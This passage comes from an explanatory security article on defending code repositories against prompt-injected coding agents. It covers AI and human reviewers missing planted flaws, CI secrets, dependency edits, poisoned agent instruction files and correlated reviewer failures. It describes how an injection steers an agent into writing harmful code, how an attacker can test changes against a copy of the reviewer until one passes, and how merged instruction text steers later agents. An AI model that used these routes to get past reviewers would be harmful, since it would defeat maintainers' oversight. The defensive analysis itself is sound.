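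The results also confirm that passing tests are weak evidence of safety. All three reviewers ran the project's test suite more often in the reviews that missed an attack than in those that caught one. In one case, Sonnet 5 ran 22 tests and about 800,000 rounds of fuzzing (automatic testing with generated inputs), saw no failures and approved the attack. Reviewers who wrote their own test inputs caught more attacks, although they may have written them because they already suspected something.

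CyberDual covers only memory errors in C and C++, so its rates may not apply to a date library in another language. The attackers in its tests were models told to attack, whereas an injection must first get an agent to write the harmful code. The agent may refuse, as Sonnet 5 did in 22% of its attack assignments and Opus 4.8 in 15%.

AI reviewers did much worse on real mistakes. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight models each review 265 historical changes that had introduced a vulnerability into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL, with no hint about the flaw. The best model found 78.1% of the flaws and the worst 32.5%. A flaw counted as found only if the model explained its cause correctly. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong explanation. A maintainer who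 saw such a report might have found the real flaw or dismissed the warning as a false alarm.

These flaws were accidental, and they may be harder to find than the ones CyberDual's attackers invented for single tasks. Reviewers missed at most 2.3% of the invented flaws, but even the best model missed 22% of the accidental ones. If attackers learn to imitate the accidental flaws that reviewers tend to miss, the miss rate for deliberate flaws will be higher than 2.3%.

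Li, Cui and colleagues (September 2026) reported in *What's in Your Agent's Context?* that files in a change can also steer the AI agent that reviews it.

### Human review under a growing load

The evidence on human reviewers is less direct. All 265 of those historical flaws got past the projects' own checks before the merge, but nobody knows how many other flaws the reviewers caught. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined AI agents' pull requests that projects had accepted or rejected without discussion. Adding or removing vulnerabilities made no difference to a change's chance of acceptance. That may not mean much, because at least 93% of the changes in each group left the number of vulnerabilities unchanged.

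Older research suggests that security gets little attention in ordinary code reviews but that careful reviewing helps. *SeRe* cites one study in which only 1% of review comments in Chromium, the project behind Google's browser, were about security. In another study, which covered 3,126 open-source projects, those with more thorough reviews tended to have fewer vulnerabilities, while the number of reviewers made little difference.

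Thoroughness takes time, and coding agents increase the number of changes to review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technology chief had asked engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early-2025 figure. (This calculation covers the 564 developers with at least three active months.)

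The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that got an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, so ordinary quality may not have suffered much. But this is poor evidence about planted flaws, because people undo a change only when they notice a problem with it. The company also set no limit on its spending on AI tools, which makes it an unusual case.

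In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in the open-source AI projects it studied, AI-written pull requests typically got human review less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

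The date library's maintainer can probably read one leap-year fix line by line, but a maintainer who asks agents for fifty fixes a week probably can't read every one that carefully.

### CI that runs before the review

Code review can't prevent harm that happens before the review. When the agent pushes its branch, CI may immediately run the new code in a job that may have access to secrets. GitHub withholds secrets from forks by default, but this doesn't apply to the agent's branch because it is in the project's own repository.

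GitHub makes an exception for its own agent, Copilot. It treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so CI doesn't run on Copilot's changes until a person approves the run (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). This protection slows down testing, and administrators have been able to switch it off since March 2026. The setting to leave on is "Require approval for workflow runs". GitHub warns that without it, unreviewed code could gain write access to the repository or reach the project's secrets.

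GitHub advises whoever approves the run to look especially closely at changes to workflow files. The approver should also read changes to tests and build scripts, since the job will run those too.

Other agents need a different setting. In June, GitHub (2026) previewed workflow execution protections, which let administrators list who can start CI jobs and which events can trigger them. The rules can distinguish people from apps, according to GitHub's March roadmap (2026). The date library's maintainer could leave the agent's app off the list and start the tests personally after reading the change.

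Since 28 July, GitHub has also held suspected malicious CI runs in public repositories until someone with write access approves them, as TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) reports. The hold needs no configuration, but it works only if GitHub recognises the attack.

The most dependable way to limit the harm is to give no secrets to jobs that test unmerged code. Those jobs also shouldn't share a cache with a release job the way Cline's did.

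### Private data in commits and comments

The agent can also leak private data before anything is merged. If it puts the data in a public commit or comment, anyone can copy it immediately, and deleting the branch later won't remove those copies.

The token's repository limit and the sandbox's read limit help most here, because they leave the date library's agent almost nothing private to publish. GitHub's push protection also helps against accidental leaks by rejecting pushes that contain secrets in formats it recognises.

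A company whose agents work on private code can't prevent leaks by limiting reads. It can keep the agents' output private until someone has checked it, for example by staging writes for a person to approve, but the check has to happen before publication rather than before the merge. Even then, a reviewer may miss a few lines of private code reworded as an innocent comment.

### Changed dependencies

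If the agent is allowed to edit the file that lists the project's dependencies, it can do harm with a single line that adds a package or changes a version. The harmful code is in the package, so someone who reads only the change sees a plausible name and a version number.

For the leap-year fix, the maintainer can forbid changes to the dependency list and to the lockfile, which records the exact versions to install. The proxy can enforce this if it compares file names, and so can the job that checks a staged write. For tasks that need a new package, the maintainer can use a CODEOWNERS rule to require a separate approval for those two files.

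Some package managers, including pnpm, can also refuse versions until they are a set number of days old. A one-day delay would have kept out the unauthorised Cline release, which was available for only about eight hours. It wouldn't help against a malicious package that nobody noticed for a month.

### Instruction files that steer later agents

Once a maintainer merges an edit to AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, it can steer later agents long after the stranger's issue that led to it is gone. The merge also makes the text more trusted, because GitHub's integrity levels rank merged content highest. An attacker could therefore use a minor task to influence a more important one. Li and colleagues demonstrated attacks on 12 agents, including Codex and Claude Code, and showed that planted text can persist into later sessions and reach other projects on the same machine.

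Projects rarely review changes to instruction files carefully. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied 2,870 pull requests that changed these files in popular repositories, and 71.9% got no substantive review of that change. The true share may be higher, because the sample included only pull requests with at least one comment from someone other than the author. In 69% of cases, the instruction file was part of a larger change, usually one that included code, so a reviewer could easily overlook it.

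Three AI agents reviewed the same changes with access to the full repository and raised only 1.3–3.9% of the 1,962 concerns that human reviewers had raised. Most of those concerns were about ordinary faults, such as missing, outdated or unnecessary instructions, so the figures don't measure how often the agents would catch malicious edits. But some were about security. For example, one maintainer warned that a permission file gave agents a shell tool that a prompt injection could exploit.

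The maintainer can prevent most accidental approvals by treating instruction files like release scripts. The proxy can reject any push from the agent that changes them, or a CODEOWNERS rule can require the file owner's approval. Requiring separate pull requests for changes to instruction files would also help.

### Why layers don't simply multiply

It is tempting to multiply the failure rates of these defences. Suppose 2% of injections steer the agent into writing a harmful change, and 10% of harmful changes pass review. (Both numbers are invented.) The chance that an injection gets a harmful change through both layers is

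$$P(\text{steered and passed}) = P(\text{steered}) \times P(\text{passed} \mid \text{steered})$$

If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is 2% × 10%, or 0.2%. But the 10% is the reviewer's average miss rate over many kinds of harmful change, and the attacker needs only one that works. An attacker who can run the same reviewer on a copy of the repository can test changes until it approves one, and then use it. The miss rate then rises towards 100%, and the chance of both failures rises towards 2%.

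The earlier invented figures for the date library were two encounters with planted text a year and a $2 million loss from a poisoned release. With those figures, the expected loss is $8,000 a year if the layers are independent and $80,000 a year if the attacker can always choose a change that passes.

The joint chance could also be lower than 0.2%. It may be harder to get an agent to write a change subtle enough to pass review, so the attacker may have to accept a lower success rate at the first layer to get a higher one at the second.

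In CyberDual, the reviewers missed the same attacks more often than chance would predict, even though the attackers never saw the reviewers' instructions. Sonnet 5 missed 14.3% of the attacks and GPT-6-Sol missed 9.2%, so about 1.3% would have gotten past both if their misses were independent. But GPT-6-Sol caught only 69% of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed, so up to about 4.4% got past both. If the misses of all three reviewers were independent, one or two of the 1,088 attacks would have gotten past all of them, but 28 did.

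Part of this gap exists because some attacks were harder for everyone. Calculating the expected number separately for each of the three hiding places raises it to about four, still far below 28. The eight models that reviewed real historical flaws show the same pattern. Of the 265 flaws, 23 were missed by all eight models, but if the models' misses had been independent, there would probably have been none.

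A second reviewer is still worthwhile. Adding GPT-6-Sol to Sonnet 5 would cut the misses by about two thirds, rather than the nine tenths expected if the two models' misses were independent. People and AI can also miss the same things, as the testers and the classifier did in Anthropic's permission experiment.

Checks are less likely to fail together if they work in different ways. If two language models review the same change, one misleading explanation may lead both to approve it. For the leap-year fix, the maintainer could add a test that compares the library's answer with the calendar rule for every year from 1 to 3000, and keep that test where the agent can't edit it. The wording of the stranger's issue couldn't change the test's result. The test would catch any wrong answer in that range, but not a harmful change to the code that decides when a login has expired.
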